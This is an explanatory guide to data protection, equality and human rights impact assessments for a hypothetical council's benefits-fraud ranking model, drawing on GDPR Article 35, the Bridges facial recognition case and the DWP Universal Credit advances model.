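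Some methods avoid adding up scores, for instance by rating each right separately or by having a panel of patients and clinicians discuss the harms, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for medical imaging data. Canada could also keep its score but place any project with a "very high impact" on rights, health or economic interests at Level III or above, whatever its other answers, even those about audit trails. If the council's team gave that rating to the risk of a family losing its home, a person would have to make the final decision on every claim.

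## Data protection impact assessment

The Canadian questionnaire is optional for the council, but Article 35 of the GDPR requires it to carry out a DPIA before any processing of personal data that is likely to be high-risk. "Processing" covers nearly anything an organisation does with data, including storing records and training a model on them.

Before the GDPR, European law required organisations to notify a regulator before most data processing. Rijo explains in *DPIA* (2026) that the GDPR replaced this system with self-assessment. The council now assesses the risks itself and must be able to show a regulator how it did so.

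### When the duty applies

Article 35 lists three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, when it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a place open to the public

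The council's ranking probably counts as automated evaluation. Article 35 does not require a machine to make the decision alone, so having an investigator make the final decision does not exempt the council from the duty. If the council also scores claims for disability benefits, it will be using health data on a large scale.

For anything not on this list, the controller has to judge the risk. The Article 29 Working Party published nine criteria to help. Processing that meets two of them needs a DPIA in most cases, though one can be enough. The table applies all nine to the council's project.

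| Criterion | Does the ranking meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes. The model scores every claim, using details of people's finances and behaviour. |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Possibly. An investigator decides, but may simply follow the score. |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes, if the council rescores every claim each week to look for changes. Doubtful if it scores each claim once. |
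| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes. Claim files contain bank statements, and some contain medical evidence. |
| Large-scale processing | Yes. The council pays benefits to tens of thousands of residents. |
| Matching or combining datasets | Yes. To train the model, the council joins claims to old investigation files. |
| Data about vulnerable people | Yes. Claimants depend on the council for income and can hardly refuse. |
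| Innovative technology | Probably. The council has never used machine learning on claims. |
| Processing that stops people exercising a right or using a service | Possibly. A high score can lead to a suspended payment. |

Five criteria clearly apply, so the council needs a DPIA even if the other four do not. Those four are still worth discussing because most depend on choices the council has yet to make, such as whether to score each claim only once and whether to keep paying people during a check.

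By contrast, a chatbot that tells residents when to put their bins out might meet only the criterion on new technology, and the council could reasonably decide against a DPIA. If residents started telling the chatbot about their debts and illnesses, it would also be handling sensitive data, and the council should reconsider that decision.

### The four required contents

Article 35 sets minimum contents for a DPIA but prescribes no format. *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, lists these contents as a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that will address those risks.

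Most of these steps are common to other assessments, but the test of necessity and proportionality is more distinctive. Under the EDPB template, the council would have to show that the ranking is effective and that no less intrusive method would work, with evidence about the alternatives it considered. It would then weigh the benefits against the effects on claimants' rights.

In an invented example, investigators check 2,000 claims a year. If they choose claims at random, they find 100 overpayments. If they follow a few simple rules, such as checking people whose address differs from the one on their tax record, they find 300. In a trial on old files, the model finds 360. The model clearly works, but to judge whether it is necessary, the council has to decide whether the 60 overpayments that the rules would have missed justify profiling tens of thousands of people. The trial probably also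 overstates the model's performance, because the old files cover only people whom investigators had already chosen to check.

Public bodies often have a large figure for the benefits of such a system but nothing to compare it with. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main welfare payment for people of working age, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The estimate appears in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Such a figure can support an argument about proportionality, but it can't establish necessity without an estimate of what a less intrusive method would save.

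The template has one table for harms that arise when processing goes to plan and another for harms from accidents, breaches and malfunctions. The first table should include the harm to honest claimants who are ranked at the top of the list, since any ranking will put some honest people there. Harm from the theft of a laptop containing scores goes in the second table.

Both sets of harms then go into the risk ratings, so the same false accusation counts as a harm in the proportionality test and again as a risk to reduce. During the Board's consultation, d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, asked for a clearer relationship between the two exercises and more practical criteria for judging severity and identifying less intrusive alternatives. The council would notice that these criteria are missing, because the template provides an empty box for the argument about those 60 cases but no test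 for deciding it.

### Describing a model that does not exist yet

Training a model counts as processing, so the council must write the DPIA before its data team starts work on the old files, when nobody knows which data the model will need. But the template requires the council to give "specific and explicit" reasons for its processing and justify each item of data. A reason such as "exploring our records for insights" would not be enough.

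Investigators compiled the old files to settle individual cases, but the council now wants to use them to train a model. In the template's section on secondary uses, the council would also have to explain why this new use is compatible with the original purpose.

The council could write the DPIA in two versions. The early version would cover only the experiment: which files the team may copy, who may see them, when the team will delete them, and a rule that no score reaches an investigator. Once the team knows what data the model uses and how often it is wrong, the council would write a full version and decide whether to use the model on live claims. Article 35 already requires a review at least when the risk changes, and the template includes a version log. The council would have to make sure that approval of the experiment was not treated as approval of the system, because by the time of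 the full version it will have spent money on a working model and will find it harder to say no.

### How much training data is necessary

Data scientists often want every field they can get, because they can't tell in advance which ones will improve a model. The GDPR allows a controller to use only the data it needs.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), for private organisations that collect training data from websites, suggests ways to reconcile the two. Developers can define precise criteria before collecting anything, filter out certain categories of data, and consider synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real records.

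The draft does not apply to the council, which could still borrow its idea of setting criteria in advance and then remove each field in turn to test whether the model needs it. If the model finds 360 overpayments with a log of claimants' phone calls and 357 without it, the council will struggle to justify using the log. Synthetic data would help less, because artificial claims based on the old files would protect claimants' privacy but reproduce the old pattern of suspicion.

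### When a score is wrong about somebody

Personal data must be accurate, a requirement that is straightforward for a date of birth but difficult for a prediction. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) raises concerns about the accuracy of what recommender systems infer about people. These systems choose what each user of an online platform sees. The Board also says that showing somebody particular content may amount to a legal "decision" when the consequences are serious. The council should therefore consider whether its ranking could count as a decision before describing it as only a way of sorting files.

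In the trial, 1,640 of the 2,000 claimants with the highest scores had no overpayment. The scores may still be a sensible way to order the list, since the model found more overpayments than the rules did. But if investigators read a high score as "probably cheating", they will be wrong about at least 82% of the people they check.

The template has a space for quality measures or thresholds for each item of data, where the council could enter the 82%. It could also replace the red flag on investigators' screens with a note that 18 in 100 similar claims had an overpayment. Claimants have no way to prove that a score of 91 should have been 40, but they can prove that the council has their rent wrong, so it should let them check the facts behind their scores.

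### Buying the model from a vendor

If the council buys the model, it must still carry out the DPIA, because the duty falls on the controller. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), another law firm's briefing, likewise says that under the British rules on automated decisions, buying a tool does not transfer responsibility to the vendor.

A vendor that only runs the model on the council's instructions is a "processor" and must help with the DPIA. A vendor that also uses claimants' records to improve the product it sells to other councils has chosen its own purpose and is probably a controller for that part of the work. The EDPB's draft on web scraping recommends deciding such questions case by case.

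The council may find it harder to get information from the vendor than to settle the legal roles. The vendor knows what data it trained the model on and how often the model fails, but may treat both as trade secrets. The council should ask for these facts before it signs the contract, while it can still go to another supplier.

### The data protection officer and the regulator

Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, an independent adviser on data protection law. The council has to ask its officer for advice on the DPIA, and the officer then monitors how the council carries out the assessment. The advice is not binding, but under the template the council must record it and explain how it acted on it. The GDPR also requires controllers to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

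If the risk is still high after all the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the council to consult the regulator before it starts the processing. The regulator has eight weeks to reply in writing and can take another six weeks if the case is complex. A council that applied on 1 March might wait until 7 June. The regulator can also use its other powers, which include banning the processing.

The GDPR lets EU countries require consultation about work in the public interest, such as social protection, even where the remaining risk is low. A council in the EU should therefore check its national law before relying on its own risk rating.

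Otherwise, controllers rate their own residual risk, so they have the same incentive to give a low rating as departments filling in the Canadian questionnaire. A rating of "medium" avoids a delay of up to 14 weeks. The regulator may disagree later, since it can examine the DPIA during an audit or investigation, as Matheson points out. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo.

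The maximum fine for failing to carry out a required DPIA or to consult the regulator is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The British equivalent is £8.7 million or 2%. Breaches of the British rules on automated decisions carry a higher maximum of £17.5 million or 4%.

### The inquiry into Snap's chatbot

The best-known case about a DPIA for an AI product concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. That October, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks before launch, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17.

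Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment. The ICO closed the case in May 2024, satisfied that the new DPIA complied with the law. Snap paid no fine and kept the chatbot.

The inquiry led to a better assessment, but only after the public had been using My AI for months, and Article 35 is meant to find risks before use begins. Courts can also intervene late. In the 2020 Bridges case, the Court of Appeal criticised a Welsh police force's DPIA for facial recognition that the force had already used in public.

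### Plans for a common European template

The EDPB adopted its template on 10 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), national regulators will then either adopt it as their only template or align their own with it. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Organisations may use the draft but do not have to.

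A pending change to the GDPR could make a common DPIA template binding. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify several EU digital laws. Each national regulator now publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA. The bill would replace these with a single EU list and add a compulsory list of processing that needs no DPIA, along with a common template and method. The EDPB supports common lists and templates, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

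The institutions have differed over who should finalise the lists and the template. In the Commission's version, the Board drafts them, and the Commission reviews and adopts them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from June, lets the Board establish and publish them itself. The Commission "may" then adopt the template through an implementing act, which would give it legal force. The existing national lists would remain valid until the Board published its own.

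The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament also has a position, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that it had none on 22 October. For now, a local council in the EU should follow its national regulator's list. The list of exempt processing may matter more than the template, because a team whose project is on that list will have no legal duty to write a DPIA.

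### What has changed in Britain

Most of the data protection reforms in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026. The law previously prohibited organisations, with some exceptions, from making fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Organisations may now make such decisions more freely, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

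These rules apply to the council only if no person plays a meaningful part in its decisions. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, as summarised on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, requires the reviewer to take an active part and understand the system's logic and limitations. Having a person design the system is not enough. An investigator who reads the whole file before suspending a payment would probably meet this standard, but one who approves fifty suspensions in a morning because the software recommended them would not.

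In that second situation, the council would have a serious problem with claims that contain health data, because fully automated decisions that use special categories of data are still generally prohibited, with narrow exceptions. Calling the ranking "decision support" would not help. The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers recruited staff and found that many used that description for tools that in practice made the decisions.

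The reforms kept the duty to carry out a DPIA, and the draft guidance says that automated decision-making will probably require one. The ICO planned to publish the final guidance in the summer of 2026. Since 12 May it has also been legally required to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expects to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. A British council that writes its DPIA now should therefore plan to review it when the code appears.

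### Harm without personal data

Article 35 applies only to personal data, so a harmful system can fall outside it. Suppose the council builds another model to allocate its benefits advisers among the city's districts. It uses only the yearly number of visits to each district's advice desk, and nobody could trace those totals back to a person. One district has few recorded visits because its bus service is poor, so the model allocates its adviser elsewhere. Some residents then miss out on benefits because they have nobody to help them claim.

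The council would not need a DPIA for this model. It handled personal data when it counted the visits, but the counting put nobody at high risk. A stakeholder impact assessment would be more likely to find the harm.

Whether the GDPR applies depends on how anonymous the data are. If one "district" is a single block of flats with four claimants, someone might be able to identify them from the totals, and the GDPR would apply again.

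### Rights beyond privacy

Where the GDPR applies, a DPIA should cover more than privacy. Article 35 refers to people's "rights and freedoms", which, according to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, mainly concerns data protection and privacy but may also include freedom of speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. The GDPR's introductory notes mention financial loss and social disadvantage as possible harms. The council's DPIA should therefore cover the risk that a rent payment is wrongly suspended, even if the council keeps every file secure.

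The required risk assessment covers only "data subjects", the people whose data the controller processes. If a council suspends a claimant's payments, her landlord may lose rent, but the council can leave him out of the assessment and still meet the legal minimum unless it also processes his data.

In practice, DPIAs tend to be narrower than the law requires. The EDPB template has a column for effects on rights and freedoms but no list of rights to work through. The minimum set of threats that teams must consider covers only security: unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. The DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines a DPIA with the fundamental rights assessment in the EU AI Act, has separate parts for the AI system and for risks to people, so a team using it is less likely to assess only security.

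The ICO's work on recruitment similarly found that employers might not be giving enough thought to the context in which they used automated tools, or taking adequate steps to make the results fair, according to Inside Privacy. These employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so others may well be doing worse. The council could make the same mistake if it fills its DPIA with details of encryption and access controls but never checks whether the ranking sends investigators to lone parents twice as often as to anyone else.

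## Equality impact assessment

A British council has a separate duty to have "due regard" to equality, so it would have to consider those lone parents even if its DPIA never mentioned them. This public sector equality duty comes from section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, and an equality impact assessment (EqIA) is the usual evidence that an authority has met it.

### What the duty covers

Section 149 requires authorities to consider the need to eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation, give people with a protected characteristic the same opportunities as everyone else, and foster good relations between different groups. The council should therefore ask both whether the ranking singles out disabled claimants and whether the project could make it easier for them to claim. It should also consider its publicity, since a press release about "catching cheats" might turn residents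 against their migrant neighbours.

The Act protects nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, marriage and civil partnership counts only towards the aim of eliminating discrimination, and complying may mean treating some people more favourably, where the Act allows it. For example, the council could give disabled claimants longer to answer its letters.

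The duty grew out of the Stephen Lawrence inquiry, which reported in 1999 on the police response to the racist murder of a Black teenager in London. Until then, a public body was generally liable only after someone proved that it had discriminated. Parliament wanted public bodies to look for problems themselves.

### What courts mean by "due regard"

The classic account comes from *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a 2008 case about post office closures. Later judges refined its principles, and the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) applied them to an AI system. For the council they come to this:

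- It must consider equality before and while it decides. If it signs a contract in March and starts the EqIA in May, it is too late.
- It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind. A form with "no impact" in every box proves very little.
- It can't delegate the duty. A consultant may gather evidence, but the people who make the decision have to consider it.
- The duty continues after launch, so the council must look again when it retrains the model or the rules change.
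- It should keep a record. *Brown* treated this as good practice, and the Court of Appeal left it out of the principles it emphasised in *Bridges*.

An authority that lacks relevant information must also get it, which often means consulting the groups concerned. Once it has properly understood the effects, it decides for itself how much weight to give them. The council could go ahead knowing that its ranking will burden older claimants, as long as the burden does not amount to unlawful discrimination.

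A claimant can't sue for damages simply because the council neglected the duty. She has to ask for judicial review, in which a court examines how the council reached its decision and may declare it unlawful or quash it.

### Where the assessment itself is compulsory

Regulations require most English public bodies to publish information each year showing how they comply with the statutory equality duty, but these bodies are not legally required to write an EqIA for each new policy.

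Regulations in Scotland and Wales go further. The Scottish regulations, from 2012, require listed authorities to assess new and revised policies against the three aims, and to publish the results if they go ahead with the policy. The Welsh regulations, from 2011, also require an assessment, and a published report if the likely impact is substantial. A council in Cardiff or Glasgow that launched the ranking without an assessment would break these regulations, even if it had taken other steps on equality.

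Northern Ireland has its own system under section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998. Public authorities there need an equality scheme, which sets out how they will assess their policies and consult people about them. Section 75 also covers political opinion and whether people have dependants, neither of which is a separate characteristic in the 2010 Act.

Private firms must not discriminate, but the equality duty binds them only when they exercise public functions. A company that sells software to the council has no duty under section 149. If the council hired the company to investigate claimants on its behalf, the duty would probably apply to that work.

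### An EqIA for the benefits ranking

The team starts with evidence on each characteristic. The council knows every claimant's date of birth but probably has little data on religion or sexual orientation, so it will need to talk to people as well as analyse its data.

| Characteristic | Where the council could look | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Dates of birth on claims | Older claimants miss online messages and seem uncooperative |
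| Disability | Disability benefits, advice charities | A fluctuating illness causes frequent changes of circumstances |
| Gender reassignment | Support groups | A change of name looks like a false identity |
| Marriage and civil partnership | Household records | Little for claimants, since the ban on discrimination in public services does not cover it |
| Pregnancy and maternity | Maternity payments | Income drops suddenly when leave begins |
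| Race | Survey answers, requests for interpreters | Two databases spell the same name differently |
| Religion or belief | Faith groups | The council books an interview on a holy day and counts the absence against the claimant |
| Sex | Claim forms | Past investigators often checked lone parents, most of whom are women |
| Sexual orientation | Support groups | An investigator takes two flatmates for a couple |

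The team then has to work out whether any of these effects would be unlawful. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. If the model added points to a claim because the claimant was a woman or a foreign national, that would be direct discrimination, and the council could not defend it by showing that the points made the model more accurate. The Act makes an exception for age, allowing direct discrimination that is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

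Indirect discrimination is more likely here. It occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify it. Suppose the model gives everyone extra points for each change of circumstances in the past year. A man whose illness comes and goes may report six changes while his neighbour reports one. He might also have a claim for "discrimination arising from disability", which is a separate wrong in the Act and doesn't require a comparison between groups.

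To justify the extra points, the council needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting public money from fraud, and a proportionate way of pursuing it. Proportionality depends on whether counting the changes helps to find fraud and whether something less harmful would work about as well. The council could leave out changes that result from illness, or use the test from its DPIA to see how many overpayments the model misses without the feature.

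Finally, the team should plan its monitoring by deciding which groups to compare, who will review the results and who can pause the ranking. It also needs to collect the right data from the start. For example, if nobody records which claimants are disabled, the team can't find out later how often investigators checked them. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* recommends publishing the EqIA, which would let advice charities point out anything the team has missed.

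### Facial recognition in Cardiff

*Bridges* shows how a public body can have both an EqIA and a DPIA and still break the law. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles, and software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. When the software suggested a match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

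Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras scanned him twice, first on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and then at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. On the first occasion, the police were looking for 382 people wanted on warrants and more than 500 suspects. The software produced ten possible matches that day, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The police could not check whether they had scanned Bridges because of the automatic deletion, and they accepted his account.

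The force had completed an EqIA in April 2017, before the trial began. It was headed "Initial Assessment", but the force found nothing it thought needed further investigation and never did another. Bridges's lawyers argued in writing that the assessment considered only direct discrimination. At the hearing they focused on what the force had failed to do since then, because the duty is a continuing one.

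The lower court sided with the police in 2019. It saw no firm evidence that this software was biased, and it thought the officer who checked each match was an important safeguard. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. It said that asking Bridges for evidence of bias "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make the authority find out whether the software is biased. The officer's check did not satisfy the duty either. People make mistakes identifying faces, and in any case the duty concerns what the authority investigated before it acted.

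An officer from the police force reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. Of these, 124 were false alerts for men and 84 were false alerts for women. But nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If the numbers were equal, men faced the higher risk of a false alert, but if twice as many men walked past, women did. The court concluded that the figures were not enough to establish whether the system was biased, and noted that the officer was not a technical expert.

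The lower court also accepted that the force kept reviewing its results, and considered this the right approach for a pilot. The appeal judges said that the duty is the same during a pilot, when gathering information is if anything more important. The same objection would apply to a council that plans to "pilot first and do the EqIA later".

The DPIA failed for a different reason. It described the technology, acknowledged that the cameras would scan large numbers of people and discussed the right to private life, but it assumed that the force's use of the cameras would respect that right. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". Because the DPIA missed this problem, it neither properly assessed the resulting risks nor proposed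 measures to deal with them. This breached section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which does for the police what Article 35 does for the council.

The court rejected Bridges's argument that the two uses were disproportionate, and it did not find that the software was biased. Its only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which was all the parties had asked for.

### When the supplier keeps its training data secret

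The software company in *Bridges* would not release details of its training data because it considered them commercially sensitive. One of its managers said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Bridges's expert, a computer scientist, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The Court of Appeal did not decide who was right. It accepted that the secrecy might be understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police had never checked the software themselves or had it checked independently.

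The judgment does not oblige suppliers to hand over their data, and a council may be able to comply without seeing it. What a council can't do is accept a general assurance and leave it there. Before signing, it should ask:

- Where did the training data come from, and which groups are missing or rare in them?
- Has anyone tested how often the model is wrong about different groups, and can the council see the results?
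- Can the council, or an independent tester bound by confidentiality, run the model on the council's own past claims?
- Will the supplier give notice of each new version, so that the council can test it again?

The third question matters most, because balanced training data do not guarantee equal results, and a model that worked well in one city may work badly in another. The fourth is easy to forget, but it matters because suppliers may update their algorithms, as the company in *Bridges* did about once a year. If a supplier refuses all four requests, the council would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps, and should look for another supplier.

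Small councils have limited power to insist on any of this. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, argues that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Until the law changes, the council is responsible under section 149 for a model that its supplier understands far better than the council does.

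### The welfare department's model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a real system much like the council's. New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, says in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that the department refused many requests for information before a National Audit Office report confirmed the model's existence in July 2022. A later annual report mentioned a fairness analysis but omitted the results, the charity noted. The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it found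 statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish such analysis, according to the Public Law Project.

The result was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often an employee then refused them. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the request. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

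| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
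| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying than the figure of 49.24 for people over 65, who made only 0.1% of the requests. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Referrals were correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But the model referred more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals' requests, so they also faced more than twice as many mistaken referrals per request.

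The department admitted that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and decided to retrain it, but kept it running in the meantime, citing "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It had some good reasons. Employees do not see the score or whether the model made the referral. They also receive a random selection of low-risk requests, so they have less reason to assume that a request is high-risk. People whom the model wrongly referred typically waited one extra day for their money.

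The assessment still has large gaps. It tested only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's optional equality questions. It classed nationality as unprotected, which is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Act, where race includes nationality. It also relied on employees' refusals to decide which referrals were correct, so if employees were quicker to refuse young people, the model would look more accurate for young people than it was. The one-day delay does not measure the effect on honest people whom employees wrongly refused.

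The department's account of alternatives was also thin, comparing the model with doing nothing and with demanding full evidence from every applicant, but not with a few simple rules. This gap matters to the justification for the model because its direct savings are modest. In a letter to MPs, the DWP put them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, though it said its wider controls had prevented much more fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department has not said what the model cost.

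Publication has not settled the argument. The DWP's official transparency record for the model, published in December 2025, withholds its architecture and training data. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, investigated whether the model discriminated against them. It closed the investigation in August 2026, after the department showed IMA staff classified information and assured them that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is evidence against direct discrimination, but it does not rule out indirect discrimination, because a model can treat nationalities differently through other data and outsiders can't check what the IMA saw.

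In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, with rates by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The answer included no rates, and its wording seems to leave out the advances model, which refers requests for review. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

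### What the equality regulator has done

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the duty in Britain. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, by the Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL), which advises the government on ethics in public life, reports that it was unclear in 2020 how the Equality Act applied to automated decisions. In 2022, the EHRC published guidance on applying the duty to AI and announced that it would look at how about 30 local authorities used AI in services such as benefits.

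The Commission's more recent work includes a new code of practice for services, public functions and associations. Berry (2026), an MP, asked in the open letter *Monitoring the impact of new guidance From The Equality and Human Rights* how the Commission would monitor the code's effects. The Commission has also warned organisations about proxy data, which are details, such as a postcode, that can stand in for a protected characteristic. This was the subject of The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event in autumn 2026. In the council's records, addresses and first names could both reveal something about ethnicity.

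### Poverty and combined disadvantage

Poverty is not a protected characteristic, so an EqIA could find no difference between groups even if the council sends investigators to the poorest claimants. This could happen if the ranking gives extra points to claimants who work irregular hours or have recently moved between cheap rented rooms, and these claimants are no more likely than others to be disabled, female or from an ethnic minority.

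Section 1 of the *Equality Act 2010* partly fills this gap. It requires certain authorities to consider socio-economic inequality when they make strategic decisions. The duty is in force in Scotland and Wales but not yet in England. *The socio-economic duty*, published by Just Fair, which campaigns for the duty, notes that Labour promised in 2024 to bring it into force. Even then, the council might argue that choosing a fraud model is an operational decision rather than a strategic one. An English council can still add a row for low and irregular incomes to its EqIA.

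Another weakness of most EqIA forms is that they assess one characteristic at a time, which can hide disparities between groups defined by more than one. If investigators check 15% of young women and older men but only 5% of young men and older women, and the four groups are the same size, the form will show a rate of 10% for men, women, the young and the old, and the team will see nothing wrong. The DWP could not look for such patterns because it had data on only one protected characteristic.

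The law is weak here too. Section 14 of the Act would have let people claim for direct discrimination based on two characteristics together, but the government decided in 2011 not to bring it into force. A claim of indirect discrimination can sometimes help. Big Issue's *DWP's 'automation' of universal credit discriminates against single mums, researchers say* reports that nearly half of working claimants of Universal Credit are single parents, and almost 90% of those are women. A practice that hurts working single parents may therefore be indirect sex discrimination, even though the Act does not protect single parents as a group. The council's team should compare working single parents directly with other claimants, because a comparison of all women with all men could easily hide the difference.

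## Human rights and fundamental rights impact assessment

A human rights assessment of the project would require the council to consider its poorest claimants, even where equality law does not protect them as a group. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both forbid discrimination on grounds that include property and social origin. A ranking that repeatedly selects people in cheap rented rooms for investigation could therefore breach human rights even if it treats men and women alike.

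The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) covers the rights in international treaties, and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers the rights in the EU Charter. The two have much in common because the Charter repeats many of the treaty rights. The duty to carry out an FRIA begins on 2 December 2027.

### Severity under the UN Guiding Principles

Most HRIAs follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles describe the "human rights due diligence" expected of a responsible company, but they are not a treaty and create no new legal duties. In due diligence, the company assesses its actual and possible effects on people, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it publicly. The HRIA is the first of these steps.

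The city council is part of the state, so it has stricter duties than a company. In Britain, for example, the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. The council can still use the Guiding Principles as a method. They also cover its relationship with a software vendor, because under them states should oversee the companies they hire to provide services that may affect people's rights.

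Assessors judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people suffer it) and whether anyone can restore those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

Suppose the council pays 40,000 claims, and one family a year is evicted after a wrongly suspended payment. The harm is severe despite its tiny scope, because it is grave and paying the missing money later does not give the family its home back. Under the principles, an organisation that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that would become impossible to put right if it waited.

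The savings from the project don't reduce the severity of the eviction. Suppose the ranking recovers an extra £400,000 a year in a city of 200,000 households, or £2 per household. A cost-benefit analysis might value the eviction at £30,000 and so favour the ranking. An HRIA does not allow the savings to offset the eviction, because the right belongs to the family, which gains almost nothing from its neighbours' £2. Similarly, the official commentary on the principles states that a company's support for human rights in one place does not offset a failure to respect them in another.

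The council may still run the ranking, but it has to deal with the risk of eviction directly, for instance by continuing to pay rent during a check. The £400,000 then matters when the council decides whether the project is worth that cost.

### The four parts of HUDERIA

The Guiding Principles were written for business in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a method specifically for AI, called HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted it in November 2024. HUDERIA covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, which designed the stakeholder impact assessment, also drafted the proposal from which HUDERIA developed, and the two methods have much in common.

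The first part is a context-based risk analysis. The team studies the problem, the system's design and where people will use it, and works out which rights the system could harm. The team also considers whether AI is a suitable solution and how much further assessment the project needs. A tool that sorts parking permit enquiries might need little more, but the benefits ranking would go on to the other parts.

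The next step is stakeholder engagement, in which the team works out who may be affected, considers what its members are likely to overlook, and consults people to check its list of harms. For example, claimants might tell the council that a suspended payment also stops them from paying for the phone on which investigators are trying to reach them.

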